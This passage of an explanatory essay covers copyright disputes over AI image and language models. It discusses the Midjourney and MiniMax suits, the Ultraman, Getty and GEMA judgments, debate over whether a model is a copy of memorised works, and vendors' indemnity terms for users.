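On 21 July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim without a trial, arguing that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement of infringement (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They had already alleged that Midjourney uses their characters in its marketing and displays infringing pictures on its public "Explore" page. On 25 August, Midjourney responded that the studios relied on unreasonable inferences and third parties' conduct, none of which amounted to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright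 claims* (2026)).

Other AI cases suggest that the motion has a fair chance. The New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). In August, Judge Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). But those cases are about text, and the ruling does not bind the court in California. The studios' allegations about marketing also bring their claim closer to inducement than mere knowledge would.

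The court had not decided the motion by mid-October, according to the most recent account, PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). If Midjourney wins, one route to liability would close, but the direct claim, which the generic prompts support best, would continue.

#### The training data

On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement about Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors reports that Midjourney must hand over a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The copy goes to cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios can question that person.

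Because the order covers captions and other stored information as well as pictures, the studios' experts could count how many pictures captioned "superhero" show Superman or Spider-Man, and compare the result with what each version of the model returns for vague prompts. A high share would support the explanation that ordinary words became indirect anchors during training, and would suggest that Midjourney could have predicted the problem. The results may stay confidential unless they appear in a public filing or at trial.

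#### MiniMax

On 16 September 2025, the studios also sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. According to Bloomberg Government, they accuse MiniMax of advertising its ability to copy famous characters, under the slogan "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". The slogan alone could describe a lawful tool for making original films, but combined with advertisements that show famous characters, it is closer to the active promotion that can still create contributory liability after *Cox*. As with Midjourney, this evidence supports liability much more strongly for users who wanted the characters than for those who did not.

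### Judgments in China, England and Germany

Courts abroad have already ruled on some of these questions, but none of the best-known judgments involves a truly vague prompt.

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a Chinese website that sold pictures generated by another company's model. Users who asked for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, received pictures substantially similar to him. The court held that the website had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. It ordered the website's operator to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and to use measures such as keyword filtering so that normal prompts about Ultraman would not produce infringing pictures. It refused to order the deletion of training data because the website had not trained the model. The court also criticised the website for lacking a complaint channel and not warning users about infringement.

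A second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou, concerned a platform where users uploaded pictures of the character to train small add-on models and then shared the models. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the platform as a contributory infringer because it should have known of the infringement and had not taken the necessary steps to prevent it. The court awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in December 2024. Users had deliberately supplied Ultraman, so the platform was helping others to infringe. The service in the first case produced the copy itself, whereas this platform hosted its users' work, and the two judgments differ accordingly.

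In England, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial, so the High Court never decided whether a generated picture infringed copyright. The remaining copyright claim was for "secondary infringement", which in English law means dealing in infringing copies, not helping someone else infringe. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under the law. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. She also found limited trade mark infringement in some outputs where early versions had reproduced Getty or iStock watermarks. Getty later received permission to appeal the ruling that the model was not an infringing copy.

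A week after the Getty ruling, a regional court in Munich reached a different conclusion about OpenAI's language models. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that storing them in the models' parameters was itself a reproduction. It found that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not cover this storage, and that displaying the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers was a further infringement. The judgment was open to appeal.

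The Munich court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs, because the users had typed only simple requests and the models had determined what the answers contained. Those requests named the songs. The reasoning applies even more strongly to a vague prompt such as "videogame, plumber", because the user specifies less of what the model produces.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

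The English and German judgments reflect a wider dispute about what a model contains. If a model is a copy of the works it can reproduce, sharing the model file could infringe copyright even if nobody generates a picture with it, which would matter most for open models.

In *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object "from which the work can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", directly or with the help of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a work when someone can reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that work. The work must then be in the model in some form, because a short prompt doesn't contain enough information to produce it. This is true even if engineers can't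 identify the weights that hold the work, just as a compressed music file holds a song without containing a readable score.

Extraction is when a user sets out to get the stored work, while regurgitation is when the model produces it whatever the user intended. Returning a training image in response to a vague prompt is a clear case of regurgitation, and it is difficult to blame the user for the copy.

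*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* objects to using memorisation as a stand-in for infringement. Technical tests measure whether researchers can recover training material, often with methods that no ordinary user would try, while infringement depends on whether someone copied protected expression. The recovered material may be too common or generic to protect, and a successful recovery may show only that a model has learned a frequent pattern. The paper therefore recommends judging outputs with tests that follow the legal standards, and treating technical results as evidence of risk.

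The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cooper and Grimmelmann limit their claim to near-exact copies and do not say that every such copy infringes. The copied picture could be out of copyright, or its use could be fair. The two sides still disagree over whether a copy inside the model matters legally when no ordinary user would ever see it.

A model that can draw Mario in many new scenes may not contain a near-exact copy of any one picture, so it could fall outside Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition even though it clearly contains enough information to draw the protected character. An output test avoids this problem because a judge or jury can compare the generated Mario with the original.

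Probability also makes it harder to decide whether a model counts as a copy of a work. Unlike a hard drive, which returns the same file every time, a model may return a picture of Mario 60% of the time or once in a billion attempts. A program that fills a canvas with random colours could also produce Mario, and nobody would call that program a copy of him. Vyas and colleagues proposed comparing a model with one that never had access to the work, which could separate these cases by showing whether the likeness comes from the model or the prompt. Courts would still have to decide how large a difference in probability counts, since no statute sets a threshold.

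Whether the model itself is a copy matters little to the shopkeeper, because the flyer is a copy either way. It could matter a lot to someone who runs an open model at home. If the model file is an infringing copy, the developer who distributes it could be liable for every download, and a US court could order the destruction of copies the developer controls.

### What the service's terms leave to the user

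A contract between a user and a service can settle which of them pays, but it does not bind a copyright owner such as Nintendo, which can still sue either of them. Many services promise to cover some of their customers' legal costs, but these promises, called indemnities, mostly protect businesses.

OpenAI's "Copyright Shield", announced in November 2023, covered customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform, but not people using the free service or an ordinary personal subscription. Microsoft and Google announced similar protection for business customers the same year. Microsoft required customers to keep its filters on, and Google excluded people who intentionally tried to infringe.

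Indemnities that exclude deliberate infringement and disabled filters favour customers with vague prompts. A company whose employee typed "videogame, plumber" and left the filters on did not try to infringe, so it is more likely to keep the vendor's protection than one whose employee typed "Mario". But OpenAI's business terms have also excluded cases in which the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing. If the employee's manager recognises Mario in the image and approves it for a flyer anyway, the company may lose the protection despite the vague prompt.

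The exclusion is less likely to apply to obscure characters, because the customer has less reason to recognise them. An indemnity is therefore most useful for the copies that users are least able to catch. It may not cover other losses, such as the cost of reprinting the flyers, and the customer can void it by changing the picture.

Midjourney has warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringe, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". That threat shouldn't apply to a user who didn't recognise the character in the picture. But this is not a promise to defend the user, and a shopkeeper on a ten-dollar plan who asked for a plumber and got a copyrighted character might have to pay for a lawyer alone. Keeping the original prompt and the date of the picture would at least help the shopkeeper prove what the request was.
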